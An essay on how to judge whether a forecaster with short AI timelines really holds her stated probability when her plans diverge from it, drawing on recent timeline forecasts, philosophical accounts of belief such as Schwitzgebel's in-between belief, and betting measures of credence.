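# How to judge whether someone holds a stated credence when their actions do not match it

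## What a forecaster with a short AI timeline has claimed

People with short AI timelines are often accused of not living as if they believed them. A short AI timeline is a forecast that gives a large probability to transformative AI within a few years. Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all the work people now do at a computer, or that changes the economy as much. *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) put the charge to an online forum as a question. CyrilB had read a post whose author argued that work on AI risk no longer required goodwill toward humanity, only a sense of self-preservation, and asked readers whether they believed this and what living by that belief would look like. One person replied that AI shaped their altruistic decisions, but that otherwise they had to stay sane and get through the day. A university teacher thought the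 risk was high but meant to carry on as always because he loved his family and his job, though he mentioned his parents' four houses in a Swedish forest as a fallback. Another commenter thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years. In November 2026, Zvi summed up one section of *AI #195*, an issue of his AI newsletter, with the line "If you fully believed that, you would act differently."

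Someone whose actions seem not to match the probability they state may be professing it, that is, asserting it for reasons other than believing it, such as loyalty or gain. They may believe it but fail to act on it. Or their actions may fit the claim, and the critic has misunderstood it. The same possibilities apply to companies and AI systems that state probabilities. Philosophers dispute whether what someone says or what they do determines what they believe, but on any view, anyone judging them first needs to know what they said.

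### Credence and conduct

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A person's stated credence is the probability they report. Their acted-on credence is the probability that would make their choices sensible, given what they want. The critic complains that the two differ.

The usual standard for a sensible choice is expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, take each possible outcome, multiply the value the agent sets on it by its probability, and add up the results:

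EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An agent who follows this standard picks the act with the highest total. The p's come from the agent's beliefs and the u's from the agent's wants, and since each p is multiplied by its u, a choice reflects both. Suppose a woman can pay $10,000 for a course that will be worth $30,000 to her if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and nothing if it does not. If money stands in for utility, the course is worth buying when her credence in arrival is above one third. She says 50% but declines the course, which suggests that she acts on a lower credence than she states. But the course might be worth only $18,000 to her even if the AI arrives. She would then need a credence above about 56% to buy it, so at 50% she should decline. An observer can see that she declined, but not how much the course would be worth to her.

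### What a "2030 timeline" leaves for later

To work out how someone who believes their own forecast would act, an observer has to know which event the forecaster meant, by what date, and whether that date was a median or a most likely year. The conditions the forecaster attached also matter, as does whether the number was a model's output or the forecaster's overall view.

Take a forecaster who is 35 in 2026. She gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 75% by the end of 2040, and 90% by the end of 2058, the year she turns 67. Her numbers already allow for the chance that governments or companies slow things down, and they are her considered view, doubts included. If someone asks for her timeline she will probably say "2030", because that is her median, the date at which she gives even odds. What she holds is a probability distribution, a spread of probability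 over all the possible arrival dates:

| Period | Her age at the end of it | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 39 | 50% | 50% |
| 2031–2040 | 49 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2058 | 67 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2058, or never | – | 10% | – |

So she thinks it as likely as not that she will enter 2031 without transformative AI. If that happens, and she has learned nothing else in the meantime, she should give 50% to its arriving in the following decade (25 of the remaining 50 points) and 20% to its not having arrived by the end of 2058. Her forecast in 2026 therefore implies a one in four chance that she turns 50 before it arrives, which is one reason saving for retirement need not be pointless on a short timeline. A critic who hears "2030" and assumes she has no plans past that year ignores the 50% chance she gives to its not arriving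 by then. Similarly, Zvi argued in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post of November 2026, that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

Her distribution is also lopsided. If the first 50 percentage points fall mostly in 2027 to 2030, that is about 12 points a year, compared with 2.5 a year in the 2030s and less than one a year after that. Her most likely year (the mode) is then earlier than her median. She may not have a finite average arrival date, since any probability she puts on "never" rules one out.

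*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a well-known case of confusion between mode and median. Many readers took the title for the authors' forecast. A co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his modal year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the co-author suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario. Eli Lifland, another author, said in *50*, a 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that they had accepted a less likely story in exchange for detail, because a specific story gives people a hypothesis to examine. Criticizing Lifland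 in 2025 for living as though the world would still be there in 2029 would therefore have attributed to him a view he did not hold.

Even two forecasters with similar medians can be far apart further out. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August for an automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding:

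| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three have short timelines in the ordinary sense. Their medians lie within 26 months of one another, but their 90% dates span forty years. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that even this first milestone comes after April 2030, while Lifland gives the same chance that it comes after October 2070. The same thirty-year plan would therefore be much stranger coming from Kokotajlo than from Lifland.

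### Which event

Forecasters usually call what they are predicting "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but the term has no fixed meaning. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks whether anyone will be able to score the last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which reads "AGI 2027" and comes with no definition. The report's publishers graded their ten predictions from the year before, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without knowing what would make "AGI 2027" true, nobody can grade it or say how someone who believed it would act.

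Where forecasters do give definitions, their dates differ by decades depending on the definition. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts it regularly surveys when they expected AGI, and the median expert's date was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In that survey, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI company could replace its programmers with AI long before any system met that definition.

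A looser definition of AGI can make the predicted date earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article in Romanian, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers that defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of those surveyed, 22.3% said such a system already existed. The company Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces the phrase to an essay by the company's head, Dario Amodei, who uses it to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticizes a definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict, because it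 includes robotics, which lags behind, and too loose, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Much of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the panel's must come from disagreement about AI, not just from different definitions. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a "top-expert-dominating AI", one at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In raw ability, that is a higher bar than the panel's 90th percentile professional, yet *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's requirements about price and commercial release cannot account for a gap that wide.

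To judge whether someone's conduct fits their timeline, we need to know when they expect the event that would change what they have reason to do. Zvi distinguishes several events a timeline may refer to, including AI systems taking over AI research, some impact in the physical world, the point of no return (after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome) and the death of everyone. These could be years apart. One person who answered CyrilB thought that even if 99% of fully remote jobs became automatable in six to eight years, it might take another five to twenty to displace most of the human workforce. Someone with that view can expect startling AI by 2032 and still expect to earn a salary in 2045, so keeping their job is little evidence of whether they expect startling AI by 2032.

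### Conditions, models and loose talk

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave a year, assuming this happens: a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall probability reaches 50% only after 2050. This calculation is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The 35-year-old forecaster gives 75% by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for the panel.

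The AI Futures Project's August forecasts give earlier dates because they assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for instance, government intervention to slow it. The project admitted that it had been unclear about this before, because its supplementary materials implied an allowance for such slowdowns while some authors explicitly assumed there would be none. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But a slowdown may happen, and people have to act with that in mind. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 30% chance of a slowdown. Their overall credence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Their conduct should fit that number rather than 60%, which leaves out the chance of a slowdown.

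A forecaster's credence can differ from their model's output. When Lifland's model for *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, his own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo mostly kept his model's figures. All three were reporting all-things-considered views, meaning what they believed after allowing for the model's faults, and their choices could contradict only those views.

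Forecasts in interviews are harder to pin down. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a magazine that AGI was coming "soon". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he believes it *could* arrive within two to three years. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he *expects* it in that time. Someone with a credence of 15% can say "could", while "expects" suggests more than 50%, and neither outlet reports a probability from him. Tom's Guide adds that Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This doesn't prove that he believes less than he says, but it is a reason not to infer a precise credence from his phrasing. His colleague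 Shane Legg has been more specific. Inc. Russia reported late in 2026 that Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The Russian wording leaves some doubt about whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028, and a year is a large difference in so short a forecast.

### When they said it

Forecasters have also been changing their stated credences quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that only one of the named forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the April update, and to January 2030 in August.

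Then in November METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They would count it as having arrived at roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Lifland's previous median for its arrival had been about 2030.

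Others were less convinced. Zvi put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, it manages much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. By contrast, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found most of them too slow. Who is right has no direct bearing on whether a forecaster is sincere, because people can hold a credence that the evidence does not support, or profess a well-supported one without holding it.

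Whether an action conflicts with a stated credence depends partly on when the credence was stated. Someone who agreed with Lifland's numbers throughout 2026 might have signed a three-year lease that January, when her median for an automated coder was early 2032. By November she would have thought a much more capable system likely in 2027, with her lease running until January 2029. Signing the lease is evidence of what she believed in January. To learn about her November credence, we would have to look at what she has done since.

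## Whether words or conduct settle what a person believes

Suppose a forecaster sincerely judges that there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, but plans as if the chance were 5%. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like her believes what she says, though they have written mostly about moral and religious belief. One of their usual test cases comes from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*.

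Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equal intelligence across races convincing, and argues for it often and sincerely. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. A good comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, even though her black students make good comments just as often. The bias affects her grading, and when she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is able. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change. Does she believe that the races are equally intelligent?

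### Considered judgment

Intellectualists hold that sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, opposes this view and traces it to several well-known philosophers. Saul Kripke held that a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes it. L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition, or standing tendency, to feel that something is true when one attends to the question, whether or not one is willing to act on it. On Cohen's definition, Juliet's conduct in the classroom has no bearing on what she believes.

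The view is attractive because it makes our own beliefs easy to know. If someone asks Juliet what she believes about race and intelligence, she thinks about race and intelligence rather than going through her old grade books.

Intellectualists also argue from the intelligence of belief. Reflexes guide behaviour too, but nobody calls a blink a belief, so a belief must be something more sophisticated. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne sets out a version of this argument that he finds in Tamar Gendler's work. Beliefs must respond appropriately to evidence, and only the states behind speech and conscious judgment do so, so only those states are beliefs. For example, a visitor on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon says that the glass will hold him, and he would stop saying it if the staff told him otherwise. But he keeps trembling however much they reassure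 him. Juliet's avowals likewise came from reading the research, while her reactions to students haven't changed in response to it. By this test, she believes in equality and has no contrary belief.

Marley-Payne denies that considered speech is so responsive to evidence. One of his characters defends eating meat and will not change what he says however much he hears about the industry's cruelty, but would change it after one visit to a slaughterhouse. Another, a student of set theory, has to read a conclusive proof several times before accepting that infinities come in different sizes. Unreflective judgments are sometimes more accurate than reflective ones. Halberstadt and Levine asked basketball experts to predict the result of a game, and those who had to analyse their reasons first were less accurate than the others. Wilson and colleagues found the same for people predicting how long their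 relationships would last. Schwitzgebel has similar doubts about Juliet, whose egalitarianism he imagines as tied to her liberal politics. He thinks many liberals would be very slow to change their minds if good evidence for the other side started to come in.

So responsiveness to evidence doesn't clearly favour Juliet's words over her reactions. That removes one argument for intellectualism but doesn't refute the view, since someone could still follow Cohen and use "belief" for what people endorse on reflection.

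### The whole pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel prefers to count everything a person says, does, feels and imagines. He starts from Gilbert Ryle's 1949 account of what it takes to believe that ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this will say so without hesitation and object when others deny it. They will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) groups such dispositions into behavioural ones (what a person would do and say), cognitive ones (what she would conclude, and what other attitudes she would form) and phenomenal ones (what she would feel). Each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would consider characteristic of someone who holds it. Having the belief consists in matching the stereotype closely enough, with nothing further required inside the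 person, much as being an extravert consists in sufficiently resembling our picture of one.

Dispositions show themselves only when other things are equal. A skater who fails to warn the others because he has not seen them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in, may still believe that the ice is thin. But the excuses must have some limit, or we could attribute any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel agrees with the intellectualists that a man trembling on a glass floor believes it will hold, since he departs from the stereotype for that belief in only one narrow way and arguably has an excuse. Juliet departs from hers much more widely, in what surprises her, whom she would hire, how she grades and what she concludes about one person after another.

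Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in a state of in-between belief. She has some of the dispositions of someone who believes in equality but lacks others, so neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently run a print job. He might call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, someone who only wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a black student advising another on whether to take her class can fairly say that she doesn't.

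In-between belief is different from being unsure. Juliet feels no doubt when she argues for equality. She might side completely with equality in debate, lean mostly against it when grading, and have mixed feelings. Schwitzgebel gives this variety as one reason why a single degree of confidence often describes such people badly.

David Hunter reaches the opposite conclusion to the intellectualists. He thinks people can be alienated from their own beliefs, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he did not. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent but disowns the belief. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose, he would lean this way too, because it better captures her daily behaviour. But nobody says "I believe this, and it is false", and Hunter leaves out Juliet's best assessment of the evidence, which also affects how she reasons and what she does.

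### An argument from what matters

In his 2017 paper, Schwitzgebel argued that when the facts allow more than one way of classifying a case, we can choose the way that serves us best. He therefore set aside which account of belief makes better psychological sense. He considers "belief" one of the most important words in philosophy, so he thinks it should name the most important thing it plausibly could. He thinks that is how a person acts and reacts in general, not what she says she believes. He suggests calling what she endorses on reflection "judgment."

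He gives three reasons. Using the word this way better expresses what we value, because changing one's life is harder than talking. It keeps philosophers interested in the whole of mental life, including what people take for granted. It also makes self-flattery harder, which he illustrates with Daniel, a graduate student who says with complete sincerity that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid. Daniel defers without thinking to doctors and engineers, and when he tells a man clearing tables that the work is as valuable as philosophy, both of them sense that something is wrong. If endorsement were enough for belief, Daniel could find out what he believes about the working poor without considering how he treats them.

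Schwitzgebel admits that the argument depends on guesses about what would happen if philosophers adopted one usage or the other. He concedes that Daniel might get defensive, and that the evidence on whether blunt confrontation reduces prejudice is unsettled. He has no objection in principle to keeping the word "belief" for endorsement while also urging people to watch their behaviour, but he doubts that this would work as well. A person could accept all his observations about Juliet and Daniel and still prefer the other usage.

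His more useful point for judging a forecaster is that we attribute beliefs for two purposes. Sometimes we speak on a person's behalf, reporting what she would say, and sometimes we want to predict or explain what she does. If I believe that class starts at two, I will say so and turn up at two, so attributing that belief to me serves both purposes. Juliet's words and conduct don't match, so a belief attributed to her for one purpose may not serve the other.

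### What the mind has stored

Representationalists think the dispositions Schwitzgebel equates with belief are only symptoms of it. On their view, to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content, which plays the right part in reasoning and action. Philosophers often picture this representation as a sentence in a "belief box". Schwitzgebel objects that a sentence is either in the box or not, whereas the question of what Juliet believes seems to have no yes-or-no answer. The picture also suggests that we could know everything about how Juliet is disposed to act, think and feel and still not know what she believes, because we would not know what was in the box.

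Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that the belief box was never meant to be a theory of memory. They think the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which need not agree. David Lewis, for example, noticed that he had believed three inconsistent things about a town he knew: that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On their account, Juliet has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, stored in different fragments. She draws on the egalitarian belief when she speaks and plans, while the racist one produces her less deliberate behaviour. Schwitzgebel had objected that attributing both beliefs to her only adds confusion, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it describes how her mind is built.

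Other puzzling cases, they argue, involve trouble with access. Someone who cannrecall an old friend's name but would recognize it on a list still has it stored. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, take up this distinction and sort Schwitzgebel's examples into kinds. They class the forgotten name as a failure of access. They say that Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power in church but argues against one in the seminar room, has conflicting beliefs. They put Juliet in a third category, along with Ben, who reads that the bridge on his commute is closed but drives towards it the next morning anyway.

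Moore and Botterill discuss a version of Juliet's case in which she avows that all races are equally beautiful but responds more warmly to conventional white beauty. They say that she does believe what she avows. In their view, she also has some state below the level of consciousness that carries information and affects her responses, but it is not the same kind of thing as her conscious belief. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can steer around objects there.

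Even representationalists disagree about Juliet, and because she is an invented example, examining her can't settle the disagreement. But psychologists can test some consequences of their claims about storage. If you have stored the belief that there are eight planets and have never considered whether there are fewer than 127, you should, other things being equal, agree more quickly to the first than to the second. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an old experiment in which people who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster, and made fewer mistakes, than people who had to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups were looking for the same cards but represented the task differently. A list of dispositions can include the resulting difference in speed, but it doesn't explain it.

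This is good evidence that something structured lies behind our dispositions, but weaker evidence that we should call the stored item the belief. Schwitzgebel imagines a future brain scanner that finds "giraffes are born six feet tall" in the belief box of a woman named Andi. If asked, Andi would guess three feet, and she would be astonished to hear a zookeeper say six. He thinks most people would deny that she believes the stored sentence, despite the scan. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not worry much about what most people say, because they expect everyday talk about belief to fail in many cases and would rather follow the psychology.

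### Making sense of the whole person

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett approached belief from an observer's position. Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know, who has to work out both what they mean and what they believe from what they say and do in various circumstances. She can't begin without assuming that they are mostly right and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Dennett called a similar strategy the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the predictions keep coming true, it has those beliefs. On this interpretivist view, a belief is whatever an observer must attribute to someone to make the best sense of all their behaviour, including speech.

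It is less clear what an interpretivist should say about Juliet. A charitable interpreter will want to avoid attributing contradictory beliefs to her, and might decide that she believes in equality but is a poor judge of individuals. This interpretation would keep giving wrong predictions about her grading, because a poor judge would make mistakes in both directions and Juliet's all go the same way. Dennett accepted that behaviour may fit an attribution only partly. He also distinguished belief, which informs what we do in general, from "opinion", which is mainly verbal. Juliet could then hold the opinion that the races are equal while her beliefs are less egalitarian. Schwitzgebel reaches nearly the same conclusion, and describes his view as roughly that of Ryle and Dennett, with inner experience counted equally with outward behaviour.

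Interpretivists attribute wants along with beliefs. This matters more for the forecaster than for Juliet because an observer can't derive the forecaster's probabilities from her choices without knowing what she wants, as with the woman who declined the $10,000 course.

### Two states instead of one

Some philosophers avoid choosing between words and conduct by attributing them to different mental states. Gendler calls the automatic, habitual kind "alief". On this view, the visitor on the walkway believes he is safe but alieves that he is in danger, and Juliet has egalitarian beliefs but racist aliefs.

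Aaron Zimmerman, who also counts only the considered state as belief, supports this by pointing to how we treat people. When a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, nobody tries to convince him that the bin has moved, and nobody would argue with Ben about the bridge either. Schwitzgebel replies that we might well remind Ben of the email, and that Ben might call himself stupid for thinking the bridge was open, both of which are ways of responding to a mistaken belief. He adds that automatic responses often follow the evidence. When he starts parking in a new place, he may at once begin walking the right way out of his office without conscious thought.

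Alief seems to describe the man on the glass well. It fits Juliet less well, because her bias includes judgments, such as that one applicant is less capable than another, and because some of her automatic reactions, such as her immediate shock at blatant racism, go against the bias. Schwitzgebel raises the same objection to other proposals to divide belief into two types, because people rarely divide neatly into a thinking half and a reacting half.

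Neil Van Leeuwen's *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014) distinguishes factual belief from religious credence, a separate attitude that he thinks people typically have towards religious doctrines. "Credence" here does not mean a probability. A factual belief guides a person in every setting, forms the background to her other thinking, and gives way to contrary evidence. A religious credence guides her mainly in religious settings and does not give way to evidence in the same way. In these respects it is closer to make-believe, though people take it far more seriously. One of Schwitzgebel's characters, Duy-Anh, says sincerely that God sees everything and damns the wicked, but doesn't generally act as if he were being watched. Schwitzgebel counts him as another in-between believer, whereas on Van Leeuwen's account he could fully hold a religious credence.

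Neil Levy replied in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that ordinary beliefs also depend on context, so context dependence can't show that religious beliefs are a separate kind of attitude. Ben's belief that the bridge is closed isn't religious, yet it stops guiding him when he gets behind the wheel. Resistance to evidence doesn't look distinctive of religious belief either, if people like Marley-Payne's meat-eater are as familiar as they seem. Juliet formed her view about equality by examining the research and can defend it from the research, which is how people treat matters of fact. This counts against extending Van Leeuwen's account of religious belief to her by saying that equality is a creed she holds in seminars.

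Dennett's "belief in belief", from *Breaking the Spell* (2006), is a simpler idea. It is an ordinary belief about the value of believing. Many people think that belief in God is good and should be encouraged and protected, and they can think this whether or not they believe in God. Someone who recites the creed because she thinks people should hold it is professing it. Juliet's case must involve more than this, because she finds the arguments for equality compelling.

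### A credence that moves

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that a person has one settled state of belief. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that Juliet's credence in racial equality may itself change, being high when she is arguing for equality and lower when she looks around her classroom.

Schwitzgebel had criticized an earlier version of this shifting view. He asked what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about the matter. We want to know her general attitude, and the shifting view seems to offer only a series of attitudes tied to particular situations. Rowbottom answers that her credence need not change whenever her surroundings do. It can stay the same while she mows, washes the dishes and sleeps, and change only when something specific triggers it, such as meeting a black student. He adds that whenever we say what someone believes,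 we assume some range of circumstances, since we know that a blow to the head or a good book could change the belief.

Schwitzgebel's other criticism was that Juliet can affirm racial equality and act against it at the same time. She might agree with the conclusion of a black student's essay on racial equality while giving it too low a mark. Rowbottom replies that people can be wrong about their own credences. Juliet may think she is sure of equality while her actual credence is low enough to explain the mark. He takes this from Frank Ramsey, who thought that the strength of a belief lies in how far we would act on it, and that we often estimate it by imagining what we would do. Studies of bystanders who fail to help suggest that people are bad at imagining this. Juliet's credence might also fluctuate too quickly for anyone, including her, to notice.

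That last reply makes the view hard to test. Rowbottom admits that it would be very difficult to tell a rapidly shifting credence from an oddly divided set of dispositions, and he claims only that shifting is a possibility worth taking seriously in such cases.

He describes two mechanisms. In the more familiar one, a person's information changes, so they rely on a different conditional credence. A conditional credence is how confident someone is in one thing on the assumption of another, and we have many that we don't use. For example, Jack tells his wife that he expects no rain on tomorrow's hike, then hears a new forecast and packs waterproofs.

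Rowbottom's more interesting example is Kaipeng, a Stoic who has concluded that death is not bad and trembles on the battlefield anyway. Suppose Kaipeng's credence that death is bad is 0.1 on the assumption that his own death is not imminent, and 0.9 on the assumption that it is:

D(death is bad | death is not imminent) = 0.1

D(death is bad | death is imminent) = 0.9

In his barracks, the soldier's active credence that death is bad is 0.1, and he sincerely says that death is not bad. On the battlefield, he infers that death is imminent, a credence of 0.9 becomes active instead, and he trembles. He did not lie in the barracks, and he may not have known that he had the higher credence. As Rowbottom says, the 0.9 also shows that he is not ideally rational.

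A small change in information can end a weak belief. A priest in a crisis of faith may be only just confident enough to count as believing in God, and news of a natural disaster may lower his confidence below that threshold. People who had heard him preach would not have known how weak his belief was.

In the other mechanism, fear, wonder or irritation can change a credence directly, without any new information. Rowbottom reads Antonio this way, as a believer when the birth of a child moves him, an agnostic while mowing, and an unbeliever when the church gossips visit. If we have to say what Antonio believes in general, Rowbottom suggests that the convention is to give his credence when he is calm.

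### The forecaster who judges 50% and plans for 5%

An intellectualist would say that the forecaster's credence is 50%, because that is her considered judgment, and that her plans show she fails to act on it. This is harder to defend than it was for Juliet, whose reactions are automatic, because people usually put some thought into a mortgage or a pension. If the forecaster worked out her plan on a spreadsheet and would defend it on reflection, the plan also reflects a considered judgment, one that conflicts with her forecast. Alief can explain why she doesn't feel alarmed by her forecast, but it can hardly explain a plan she reasoned out.

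Schwitzgebel's character Nancy is closer to the forecaster than Juliet is. Nancy sincerely says that her underachieving adult son will soon be one of the top salespeople in his company, but much of her behaviour is more pessimistic. On Schwitzgebel's account, both women are in between believing and not believing. It is more accurate to say that the forecaster judges 50% and acts on 5%, and to specify which actions fit 5%, than to give her a credence of 27.5%. Someone with that credence would report 27.5% and plan for it, and she does neither. If only her pension is out of line, while her worries, her advice to friends and her choice of work all fit 50%, she resembles the man on the glass floor and we can call her a believer. If nearly everything except her answer to the question fits 5%, her sincerity doesn't count for much. In either case, she may have no reason to change her plans, because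 5% may be nearer the truth than 50%. Schwitzgebel similarly thinks Nancy may be wise to stay cautious about her son.

A representationalist would first want to know how she stores and uses her estimates. She may have a single stored estimate of 50% that she fails to use when she plans, as Ben failed to use the email, or she may have two stored estimates that she has never compared. An interpretivist would question whether her plans show a credence of 5% at all. If her wants are different from what we assumed, her plans might be sensible at 50%, and then they would match what she says.

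If Van Leeuwen's distinction applies outside religion, her 50% could be something like a creed that she acts on only among other forecasters. But a creed should not change much with the evidence, and some forecasters, including Lifland, keep revising their numbers. She might also merely believe in belief, thinking it good for people to expect AI soon because they would then prepare for it. But we supposed that she sincerely judges the probability to be 50%, and someone who only wants others to expect AI soon makes no such judgment. On Rowbottom's view, her credence could be 50% when she writes about AI and 5% when she meets with her bank. Being at the bank is not evidence about AI, so if it changes her credence, she is being irrational in the way Kaipeng was. Her statement and her mortgage would still each have matched her credence at the time.

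Several of these disagreements are about facts. Whether her credence changes between her desk and the bank is a factual question, even if the answer is hard to find out. So are whether she has stored one estimate or two, whether a reminder would change her plans, and how much of her life fits the lower number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum insist that their disagreement with Schwitzgebel is not merely verbal, because they claim that stored representations cause what people do, and that claim could turn out to be false.

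Schwitzgebel's disagreement with the intellectualists is different, and he calls it partly terminological. He and they could agree on everything the forecaster would say, do, think and feel, and still disagree about whether she "believes" her forecast. How we should use the word depends on why we are asking. We can use her judgment to predict her likely answer in the next survey, but her actions are a better guide to what she will do with her money or whether she would take her own advice. A critic who tells her "you don't really believe that" may have a point, but would be wrong to call her a liar, since she is sincere.

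## Whether a probability can be read off choices

Saying that the forecaster "acts on 5%" assumes that her plans determine a number. Many decision theorists have thought that choices do determine one, and some have thought that this number simply is the person's credence. On their view, having a credence of 50% means being disposed to choose as someone with that credence would. If they are right, the forecaster's credence is 5%, and she is mistaken about herself when she says 50%.

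### Betting rates

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that the established way to measure someone's belief was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds they would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti took up the same idea. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. For someone with credence p in its arrival, the ticket has an expected payoff of p × $100, so if she cares only about expected money, she will pay up to that much for it. At 50% she will pay up to $50. The betting interpretation runs this backwards, from the price to the credence:

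credence in A = C / S

Here C is the price of a bet on A, and S is the stake, the amount the bet pays if A is true. She has to consider the price fair, meaning that she would be as willing to sell the bet as to buy it. If the stake is $100, for example, she would want to buy at $40 and sell at $60, but would take either side at $50. The ratio C/S also has to stay the same when the stake changes, so she should pay up to $5 for a bet with a $10 stake.

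The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring credence through choices to weighing iron. We can give a lump of iron a numerical weight, even though no number is written inside it, because heavier lumps behave differently from lighter ones and we can balance a lump against copies of a standard kilogram. With a bet, the stake serves as the standard weight, and a person's credence shows in the price at which she is indifferent between buying and selling the bet.

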